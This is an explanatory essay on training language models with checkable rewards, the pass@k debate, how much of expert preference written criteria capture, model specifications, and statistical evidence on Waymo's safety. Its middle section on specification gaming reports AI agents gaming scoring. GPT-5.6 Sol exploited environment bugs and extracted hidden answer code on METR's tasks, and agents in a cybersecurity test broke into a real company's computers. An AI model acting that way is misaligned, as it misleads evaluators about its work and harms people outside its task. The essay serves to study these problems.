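AlphaZero had two advantages that most learners lack. Chess, like tic-tac-toe, can be played well using only its rules and calculation. Chess players also care almost entirely about the result of a game, so a program that pursues good results does what they want.

### Training on checkable answers

Mathematics and programming also allow automatic marking, because software can compare a final answer with the known one or run code against tests. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) defines the usual reward as 1 if the model's final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces to two papers from 2024.

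A common version has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. The training procedure gives attempt *i* the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

where *r*<sub>i</sub> is its reward. If two of eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and the others less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) notes that this frees the model from having to follow one approved solution, as it would if it were copying worked examples.

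Training on results can produce large improvements. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported on a model it had trained this way without first showing it worked solutions. The model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. It rose to 86.7 percent when the model answered each question 64 times and the researchers took the most common answer, so cancelling errors can add to the gains from training on results.

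But if all eight attempts are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that this happens with exactly the problems that require new ways of reasoning. AlphaZero rarely had this trouble, because one side usually wins even when both play badly. A curriculum is meant to give a language model the same advantage by arranging training so that the model sometimes succeeds at problems near the limit of its ability.

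### Did the base model already have the ability?

Researchers disagree about whether this training adds ability or only draws out what the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) could already do. Much of the dispute concerns pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes pass@1 as measuring reliability and pass@k as measuring how much the model can solve with repeated tries.

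A model can get better on one measure and worse on the other. In an invented test of 100 problems, the base model has a 5 percent chance of solving any given problem on each try. The trained model has a 90 percent chance on 60 of the problems and no chance on the other 40.

| Tries per problem | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

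*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* found a similar pattern in real models. The trained models did better with a few tries, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. This suggests that training made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but reduced the range of problems they could solve at all. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) adds that the result held for six training methods, and that sampling from the trained models at a higher temperature narrowed the difference but didn't remove it.

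*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) criticizes pass@k for counting right answers reached by wrong reasoning. This matters most when a model has hundreds of tries, because the answer to a competition problem is often a small whole number that the model can guess by luck. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained models did better than the base models at every number of tries. But a person or another model must judge the reasoning, which is harder than comparing two numbers.

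*The Invisible Leash* (2025) finds that current training mostly preserves, rather than extends, the range of problems a base model can solve, though it also cites reports of real extensions in subjects that the base model's training had barely covered. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments in which identical reinforcement learning strengthened different behaviours when researchers varied the base model's training text. The evidence so far suggests that this training, at least as developers usually practise it, mostly draws out existing ability.

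But whether an ability counts as "existing" depends on how many tries the model gets. AlphaZero's untrained network could have played a perfect game by luck, and nobody would say that it already knew how to play chess. With unlimited tries, almost any language model will produce almost any proof. A sensible test of whether a model already had an ability is whether it succeeds within as many tries as someone could practically run and check. If a user can't recognise the right answer among 100 attempts, pass@100 is of little use, and going from 5 to 54 percent on the first try is in practice a gain in ability.

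### Getting the score by other means

A checker that looks only at the final answer will accept any way of getting it. A learner can therefore find better methods than its teachers know, but it can also find methods that nobody wants. Training pushes a model towards behaviours that earn full marks. People would accept only some of these behaviours if they could see exactly what happened, and the score does not favour those over the rest.

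Weak optimisation often avoids unacceptable solutions because it doesn't search very far. If one attempt in 100,000 finds a loophole, a model that makes 100 attempts has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding it, while one that makes a million attempts almost certainly will. Once an attempt that uses the loophole earns a reward, training makes similar attempts more likely. The problem is worst when the intended solution is hard and the loophole is easy, because most of the rewarded attempts then use the loophole.

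Stronger optimisation doesn't always have this effect. A more capable model will also find more legitimate solutions, so it may rely less on loopholes. In chess there are few loopholes to find, because any legal win is what people wanted. The danger grows with the difference between what the score measures and what people want.

Specification gaming means satisfying a stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. Wen and colleagues' agents provide a harmless example from a task in which a weak model had to teach a stronger one to tell whether proposed solutions to mathematics problems were right. The agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. If five of eight solutions give the answer 42 and the others give 36, 40 and 54, a program can mark the five as right and the rest as wrong without doing any mathematics.

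This earns a good score, and the labels are mostly accurate. But the researchers wanted to learn how a weak teacher can train a strong student, and counting answers uses neither a teacher nor a student. Because the trick is a majority vote, it also fails whenever most of the solutions share a mistake. It still passed a check meant to catch shortcuts, because it also worked on problems from a different competition. The researchers had not predicted the tricks the agents found, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

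Unwanted methods aren't always harmless: in July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the computers of a real company, Hugging Face.

### One model, three time horizons

Gaming also makes it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. METR summarises a model's performance as a time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs.

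GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depended mostly on how METR treated these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
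|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which reasonably indicates how often the model does what someone asked. But this may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting cheating as success gives 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, which is far beyond the range that the tasks can measure. The tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

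Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. This is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The remaining runs are also not a random sample, since a model may be more likely to cheat on tasks it finds hard.

The high rate of cheating is weak evidence that stronger optimisation finds more loopholes. METR notes that the rate also depends on the wording of the instructions, and METR can count only the cheating it detects. From other test results and the general trend, METR concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors.

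*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's next round of results on 20 November. The new tests include more open-ended work that can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because somebody first has to decide what counts as a good result.

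## How much of expert judgement can be written down?

When no program can check whether a piece of work is good, developers can write down what makes it good and have a model apply those criteria. This works only as well as the criteria capture what people value. Researchers can now measure how much the criteria miss by comparing how well the written criteria predict people's choices with how well a model trained directly on those choices does.

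### Three ways to predict a choice

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, made this comparison for 42 prediction tasks in seven domains: coding, mathematics, law, academic peer review, journalism, fiction and humour. Their data contain 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements. The judgements are real decisions made outside the study, such as whether a software project accepted a change, whether a conference accepted a paper, or how many readers voted for a joke.

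For each task, the researchers built three predictors:

1. One uses only programs, which might check whether a change to some code makes a failing test pass.
2. Another adds criteria in words. A language model reads each text and scores it on each criterion, such as whether a story reads aloud without stumbles.
3. The full predictor is a language model trained on the texts and the judgements themselves. It can also use the scores from the criteria.

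They measured accuracy as the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The share of predictable preference that written criteria capture is then

$$\text{articulable share} = \frac{A_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{A_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

where each *A* is an accuracy. The articulability gap is whatever the full predictor gains over the criteria, and the verifiability gap is what the criteria gain over programs alone. Stories from a Reddit forum, where readers vote for the ones they like, have some of the largest gaps.

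| Predictor | Accuracy | Share of predictable preference |
|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 0.612 | 38% |
| Programs and written criteria | 0.665 | 57% |
| Full predictor | 0.792 | 100% by definition |

The model in the last row still ranks about a fifth of the pairs wrongly, so its result doesn't show that it has fully learned readers' taste. Some of those errors come from chance and personal preference, which no predictor could learn.

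A model that learns directly from votes can also pick up clues unrelated to quality, such as the time of day somebody posted a story. Spangher and colleagues searched for such clues and corrected for them, which lowered the full predictor's accuracy on these stories by about 0.05. They estimate that 34 to 43 percent of readers' preference is captured only by the full predictor.

### Jokes, proofs and peer review

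Written criteria captured at least 85 percent of predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only about 61 percent in fiction and peer review. These figures describe whole domains, and the criteria could do much worse on single tasks, with gaps of up to 26 percent in mathematics and 28 percent in coding.

Computers can check mathematical proofs, but people want more from an answer than correctness. On a mathematics question-and-answer website, automatic checks of correctness barely predicted which answer the asker would accept, with an accuracy of at most 0.55, presumably because a correct answer is not much use to someone who can't follow it. Criteria such as "every inference warranted" reached about 0.65.

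In the paper's appendix, the typical humour task has an articulable share of 85 percent, which puts it at the top of the lower group and next to coding. This resolves most of an apparent inconsistency in the introduction, which groups humour with fiction and peer review, where people can articulate only 61 to 85 percent of preference, but also calls it highly articulable. Jokes stand out because programs capture only about 30 percent. A language model can judge whether a joke misleads the listener and then reveals something, but nobody has a program that can.

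Even so, "humour is articulable" is too broad a conclusion. In a contest for jokes on a set theme, the full predictor scores 0.732. One calculation in the appendix puts the most that criteria could achieve above that, at 0.804, but another puts it far below, at 0.579. The estimate for Reddit jokes is more stable.

Gaps also tended to be larger where more people took part in a judgement. In peer review, criteria captured 64 percent of what was predictable about prizes, which a small committee awards, 61 percent for acceptance, and 58 percent for citations, which depend on a whole field. Across 28 tasks, the rank correlation between the number of judges and the size of the gap was 0.46. Collective tacit knowledge in groups would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. The number of people who decide was one of about forty task properties screened in an appendix, and according to the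 appendix, no single result there would survive a correction for so many tests.

### Criteria that nobody found

The researchers may have missed some good criteria. To estimate how much these could be worth, they borrowed a method that biologists use to count species they haven't seen. The fewer new species biologists find in their latest traps, the fewer probably remain to be found.

Here the "species" are criteria, which language models propose in rounds. Let μ be the fraction of proposals in the latest round that nobody had made before, and let *G* be the accuracy gained from the criteria found during the search. If the search tends to find the most valuable criteria first, the undiscovered ones are worth at most about

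$$G \times \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

For the Reddit stories, *G* was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, so the limit is about 0.009. Adding this to the criteria's accuracy of 0.665 gives 0.674, which is well below 0.792.

The evidence for the limit is weaker than the main text suggests. The researchers tested it by pretending to stop a search early and checking whether later discoveries were worth more than the formula allowed. A footnote says the limit held in all 30 tests, but the appendix lists 18 successes, 2 borderline cases and 10 failures. Most of the failures came very early in a search. From the third round on, the limit held in 13 of 16 tests.

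Criteria found by three other published methods provided a harder test of the formula. Adding them raised accuracy on the Reddit stories from 0.665 to 0.703, about four times the gain the formula allowed. The other methods' criteria exceeded the formula's limit on 10 of 13 tasks. When Spangher and colleagues included these criteria and allowed for others still undiscovered, the average share that criteria missed fell from 38 to 21 percent.

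Better criteria closed almost half of the gap, so the researchers had originally left out much that could be written down. The rest of the gap has been hard to close. Combining the scores in different ways didn't help, and improving the prompts or the model that applied the criteria helped only a little. The full predictor was also still improving as it received more data, which would make the gap larger.

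### What the gap contains

Spangher and colleagues define the gap only as what one kind of model learns and another doesn't. Although they ruled out several other explanations, they avoid calling it tacit knowledge. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and an expert might have written better ones than a language model did. A criterion can also look useless because the model that applies it is too weak to recognise what it describes.

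Two people examined texts that the full predictor rated much more highly than the criteria did. Many were clearly written or ended with a twist, and others had an unusual idea or style. These qualities can be named, but they can still be hard to judge. To apply the criterion "the idea is new", for example, a judge has to know what everyone else has written. Training on thousands of stories from the same forum gives a model a rough basis for that comparison, which a model given only one story and a checklist lacks.

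The gap affects which work gets chosen. The researchers had both predictors pick one item from groups in which people had also chosen one, and the full predictor did better in 13 of 16 tasks. When the two disagreed about which paper would be cited most, the full predictor was right 4.4 times as often as the one based on criteria. For stories, it was right only 1.5 times as often.

Language models then wrote new stories, and both predictors ranked them. On average, the full predictor's top story was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top story was at about the 60th percentile of the full predictor's. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria's top story was a scene between a master and an apprentice, with perfect marks for rising tension and payoff and none for voice. The full predictor's top story was a first-person account with perfect marks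 for voice and none for rising tension or payoff.

Spangher and colleagues conclude that selecting work by written criteria loses some unwritten preferences, whereas selecting by the full predictor mostly keeps what the criteria measure. This is plausible, and partly built into the design, because the full predictor has access to the criteria's scores but the criteria don't include the predictor's. No people judged the new stories. The researchers did not train a model on the criteria, so they haven't shown how far its writing would drift.

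### Learning from what experts do

If experts can't say everything they know, a language model might find some of the rest by studying their work. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this with mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. An earlier research team had collected conversations in which children aged about six to eleven made a mistake, along with an expert tutor's reply to each mistake. The team had also interviewed four experts and turned their answers into a three-step guide: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and decide what the strategy is for.

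Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these conversations to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and asked it to write out the experts' thinking as a series of steps. They then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics, gave them different guides, and had each person reply to five mistakes. After exclusions, 456 people remained. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for how caring they were. The researchers compared these replies with the experts' replies to the same mistakes.

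| Guide given to the novices | How far novices scored below experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 points |
| Written by GPT-4o without conversations | 0.48 |
| Written by GPT-4o from conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| Based on interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o from conversations, any number of steps | −0.09 |

The best guide reduced the gap by 0.52 points more than the experts' own guide did. The negative gap has a margin of error of about 0.7 points either way, so it doesn't show that the novices had become better than the experts.

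Replies written with GPT-4o's guide scored 0.82 points higher for how caring they were than replies written with the experts' guide, which accounted for about four fifths of the overall advantage. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The second step in GPT-4o's guide for tutors was to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, and about 60 percent of the replies written with it opened with something like "Good try". The experts' guide included encouragement only as one item in a long list of strategies.

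Experienced teachers could probably have put "say something encouraging first" into words. In Collins's terms, this looks like relational knowledge, which people can state but don't think to. GPT-4o usefully identified a habit that the interviews hadn't brought out clearly, but this isn't evidence that a model can write down what people are unable to say. In a related experiment, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, and general tips from a college's tutoring website scored about as well overall as the extracted guide. The guide did make those replies more useful, by 0.4 points, so it contained something specific to mathematics.

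The scores also came from the same model that wrote the guides. Cho and colleagues found similar patterns when a different model scored the replies, and eight experienced tutors ranked a sample of replies in roughly the same order as GPT-4o. But nobody measured whether children learned more from the replies.

This result is compatible with the articulability gap. Searching through experts' work uncovers more of their criteria than interviewing them does, and a model trained directly on their decisions can still predict some decisions that those criteria miss.

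### Are the valuable abilities the ones that rules can't express?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, draws a much stronger conclusion from a short argument:

1. Suppose that somebody could fully explain a large language model.
2. A full explanation would be a set of human-readable rules that describes what the model does on every input.
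3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
4. History has shown that expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore can't cover everything the model does, which contradicts the supposition.

Cheng infers that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly those that rules can't capture.

Step 4 is the weak point, because the historical evidence covers only the expert systems people built, not every possible set of rules. Those systems were weaker, but they had at most thousands of rules, mostly collected from interviews. LaCroix and Bengio (2020) explain in *Learning from Learning Machines* that many neural networks are exactly equivalent to a set of simple linear rules. Each unit in such a network is either active or inactive, and for any fixed pattern of active units the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so each pattern gives one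 rule. These rules exist, but nobody could write them all down or read them, because a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Language models also contain smoother functions, which such rules could only approximate.

What the argument shows then depends on what "human-readable" means. If each rule must be readable but the list can be any length, step 4 is unsupported. If a person must be able to read the whole list, the argument shows at most that no short list is enough. LaCroix and Bengio had already reached roughly that conclusion, writing that a reasonably small set of rules can't represent a deep network well.

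Cheng replies that the real obstacle, rather than length, is that discrete rules can't express variables that all depend on one another continuously. In an ancient Chinese story, for example, a cook carves an ox perfectly, and the best angle for his wrist depends on the force of the cut, which depends on the gap between the bones, and so on. But equations routinely express this kind of dependence. The formula for a cyclist's lean does it in one line, and engineers describe far more complicated systems with a page of equations that a computer can solve.

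Even if the argument worked, it would only show that rules can't capture *some* abilities, not that those abilities are the valuable ones. MYCIN's rules matched specialists at an important task. Written criteria also capture most of what is predictable about preferences in coding and law, and one tutoring guide raised novices' scores to about the level of experts'. The two studies therefore support a modest version of Cheng's view, that written rules usually leave out something of value, but count against the claim that they leave out everything of value.

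### Constitutions and model specifications

LaCroix and Bengio gave developers a practical reason not to rely on rules alone. A system that maximises something within fixed limits tends to end up at those limits. They compared it to a company that would earn more without a certain law, and so must already be operating at the limit of that law. If the law is slightly wrong, the company's behaviour will be too. They therefore favoured broad principles that people apply with judgement.

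AI companies now write such documents for their models. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles. The model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and the comparisons serve as a training signal. The list was fairly short, and most principles were a sentence or two long.

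In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, most of which explains the reasons behind it. It states a general preference for good judgement over strict rules, but acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate. It gives the example that a model trained to always suggest professional help when somebody brings up an emotional topic, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn that it should protect itself first. The constitution keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, where a mistake would be so harmful that predictability matters more.

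OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, relies more on structure. It sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's own rules outrank instructions from businesses that build on its models, which in turn outrank instructions from users. It also includes defaults that users can change, and many sample conversations with a better and a worse answer. A reader who is unsure what a principle means can look at how OpenAI applied it in the samples, somewhat as lawyers use precedents.

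### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a more detailed kind of specification, often written for a single question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to subjects such as medicine, where answers are harder to check automatically. A language model decides which items an answer satisfies, and the reward can be as simple as

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

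where *w*<sub>j</sub> is the weight of item *j*, and *c*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the answer satisfies it and 0 if not. Suppose that a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 2 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 1 for plain language. An answer that does everything except ask about the duration gets 6/8, or 0.75. An answer that satisfies all three items but buries the urgent advice under ten paragraphs gets full marks, unless somebody thought to include an item about that.

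Short rubrics can do surprisingly well. In one of Spangher and colleagues' experiments, a language model wrote eight criteria for predicting which jokes people would vote for. These reached an accuracy of 0.678, compared with 0.689 for a set of 74 criteria and about 0.75 for the full predictor. The model also repeatedly rewrote its rubric to better separate popular from unpopular jokes. Its revisions seemed sensible, favouring "earned" surprise and emotional truth over puns, but they helped only with the 48 jokes it was practising on, not with new ones.

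### Conflicts and ambiguities

The principles in a long document will sometimes conflict with each other. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts by generating more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two reasonable values. They gave these requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In more than 70,000 cases, the models' answers differed substantially in which value they favoured.

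Models from different companies might disagree just because their developers want different things, so the results for five OpenAI models are more informative. Where models disagreed strongly, frequent violations of OpenAI's Model Spec were 5 to 13 times as common. Some of the problems came from the Spec's wording. For example, a principle of assuming that users have good intentions can conflict with restrictions on dangerous information when a request would be harmless from most people but harmful from a few. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so the 70,000 cases don't show how often ordinary users run into such conflicts.

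The Model Spec was also unclear enough that three language models agreed only moderately on whether answers complied with it. Their agreement was about 0.42 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. A developer who uses one such model to enforce a specification is therefore also choosing an interpretation of it.

Better drafting can reduce this problem. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had a panel of models apply written principles to 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations. The models agreed with each other more often after the researchers revised ambiguous rules, and also when the researchers added instructions for interpreting the rules, similar to the conventions courts use to read statutes.

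People have the same difficulty with written standards, and adding text doesn't always help. Spangher and colleagues cite research by their co-author Daniel Ho, a legal scholar, in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60 percent of the time. Adding rules did not reduce the disagreement, but having inspectors review one another's work did.

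## How can reliability be shown without a complete specification?

Engineers usually show that a program works by checking it against its specification, either with test cases or with a mathematical proof that it can never break a stated condition. Both methods cover only the conditions that somebody wrote down, so a proof about following distances would not have revealed Waymo's school-bus fault.

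Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it does what people need. Validation matters more when the specification has gaps. The most direct way to validate a driverless car is to let it drive and count the crashes, but the count means little until the car has driven a long way.

### The rule of three

A car that has driven a million miles without killing anyone may be very safe, or it may have been lucky. Let λ be the true number of deaths per mile. If deaths happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of none in *n* miles is *e*<sup>−λn</sup>. A clean record rules out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate that would have made it less than 5 percent likely. The highest remaining rate is therefore the one for which

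$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to the American traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show that its rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

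If one person dies, the calculation has to include the chance of one death as well as the chance of none. The condition becomes

$$e^{-\lambda n}(1 + \lambda n) = 0.05$$

which gives a limit of about 4.74/*n*. Each further death adds another term and pushes the finish line back.

| Deaths so far | Upper limit on the rate | Miles needed to match 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*n* | 275 million |
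| 1 | 4.74/*n* | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30/*n* | 578 million |

Even a very good car could easily fail such a test. One that killed people half as often as human drivers do would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 22 percent chance of driving that far without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet 20 percent safer than human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of proving it. Their hundred cars would take about 500 years to drive that distance.

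Showing reliability takes far fewer miles when the events being measured are more frequent. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a matching rate.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not collect enough evidence about deaths before releasing self-driving cars to the public. Waymo has since driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, but while running a taxi service on public streets. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a critic who objects to gathering evidence this way. A company testing a cancer drug can't ignore trial rules on the grounds that people would die of cancer anyway, and the critic thinks carmakers shouldn't be able to either.

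Waymo acknowledges that those miles still don't settle how its fatal crash rate compares with that of human drivers. City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?* counts two fatal crashes in 220 million miles, neither of which killed anyone riding in the Waymo car. That is 0.9 per 100 million miles, but the upper limit on the true rate is 2.9. The human figure of 1.09 is only roughly comparable, because it counts people killed rather than cars involved in fatal crashes. Still, the record is compatible with Waymo's cars being either much safer than human drivers or considerably more dangerous.

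The formula also assumes that the car stays the same over all the miles, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Because of underspecification, a new version may drive differently from the old one even if their test results match, so strictly speaking the mile count should restart with each release. Waymo pools its releases because splitting the miles would leave too few per group to draw conclusions. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the effect of the whole programme so far, but it gives much weaker evidence about the version a passenger will ride in tomorrow.

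### The IIHS comparison

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, published a comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. Comparable crashes were hard to find because robotaxi companies had to report almost any physical contact until June 2025, whereas people often don't report crashes. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

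Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, dealt with this as follows:

1. They removed duplicates from 1,692 company reports covering July 2021 to December 2024, which left 977 incidents.
2. They dropped incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation switched off, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. After they also set aside two with incomplete descriptions, 736 remained.
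3. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They ignored the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side, since either might prompt a report that an ordinary driver wouldn't make.
4. They kept every crash that got a "yes" or a "maybe". There were 159, and 64 of them involved Waymo cars with no human driver.
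5. They compared these 64 with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years. They left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68 percent fewer, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. They also had 81 percent fewer crashes that injured someone. The results varied a good deal between cities.

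| City | Waymo's miles | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected at the local human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 131 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 38 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 21 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 1.9 | 4% more |

The Austin figure is too uncertain to be of much use. It is based on only two crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about one-eighth to nearly four times the human rate. The San Francisco figure may understate Waymo's advantage. Waymo's cars stayed mostly in the dense city, where crashes are usually more common, while the human drivers in the comparison came from a wider region that includes Oakland and its surroundings.

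The weakest step is the third, which relies on the researchers' judgement. As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked at whether the company reports mentioned the police. The reports did so for 68 percent of the "yes" crashes, 42 percent of the "maybes" and 16 percent of the "noes". They take this as a sign that, if anything, they counted too many crashes against the robotaxis. But the "no" group is so large that its 16 percent comes to about 92 crashes, slightly more than in the other two groups together, so it is unclear whether the count is too high or too low. Even if Waymo's cars had been in twice as many comparable crashes as the study counted, their rate would still have been 37 percent below the human one.

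Other differences are harder to correct for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may have done more of their driving on slow streets, but nobody publishes the mileage by speed limit needed to measure how much this matters.

31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed. A car with a human driver always contains at least one person who can get hurt, so some of the reduction in injuries comes from having nobody on board. Empty cars can't explain why there were fewer crashes of all kinds.

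### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's own published comparison covers five urban areas up to the end of June 2026 and also leaves out freeways. It gives almost the same percentage for injuries as the IIHS study, but both underlying rates are more than twice as high.

| Study | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% fewer |
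| Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's rate is higher partly because the company counts any crash with a reported injury, however slight. The human rate is higher because Waymo adjusts for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74 percent.

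The company also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about 3 instead of an expected 58. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were down 82 percent. Airbags go off whether or not anybody is in the car, so this is good evidence that empty cars explain only a small part of the difference.

A larger sample can greatly change how a self-driving car's safety record compares with that of human drivers, as it did in Austin. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 21 million miles there and had 84 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

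In a September 2026 post, Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That number is the difference between the about 1,024 injury crashes Waymo estimates human drivers would have had and the about 183 it counted. "Unequivocal" is too strong because the estimate depends on all the adjustments to the human rate.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, a difference that is very unlikely to be luck. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that IIHS had only 89 Waymo crashes to compare with more than 24 million crashes by human drivers nationwide. This imbalance matters little because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller group. Once the human figures include a few hundred million miles, adding billions more hardly changes the confidence interval.

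The better objection is that most of the evidence has come from Waymo itself. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends the company's data but concedes that outside analysis would be more credible. The IIHS study is an outside analysis, though it still uses crash reports and mileage supplied by Waymo. Hiding a serious crash would be risky, because companies must report such crashes to federal regulators and other people usually know about them. No federal rule requires companies to report their mileage, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* notes that no other major robotaxi operator volunteers it, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for Waymo's competitors.

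### Which human driver?

All these figures compare Waymo with the average driver, who is not an expert. Teoh and colleagues defend this comparison because it measures what happens when robotaxis replace the driving people actually do. But they add that having fewer crashes than people doesn't by itself make a car safe.

An 82 percent reduction in injury crashes leaves Waymo with 18 percent of the average human rate, so a human driver would need a rate less than a fifth of the average to match it. If careful drivers had half the average rate, Waymo would still have 64 percent fewer injury crashes than they do.

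Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was involved in 41 percent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 percent and fatigue in 2.5 percent. Removing all of those crashes would cut the total roughly in half. The shares for injury crashes may differ, but Waymo's cars probably do better than both average and attentive drivers, at least on the streets where they have driven.

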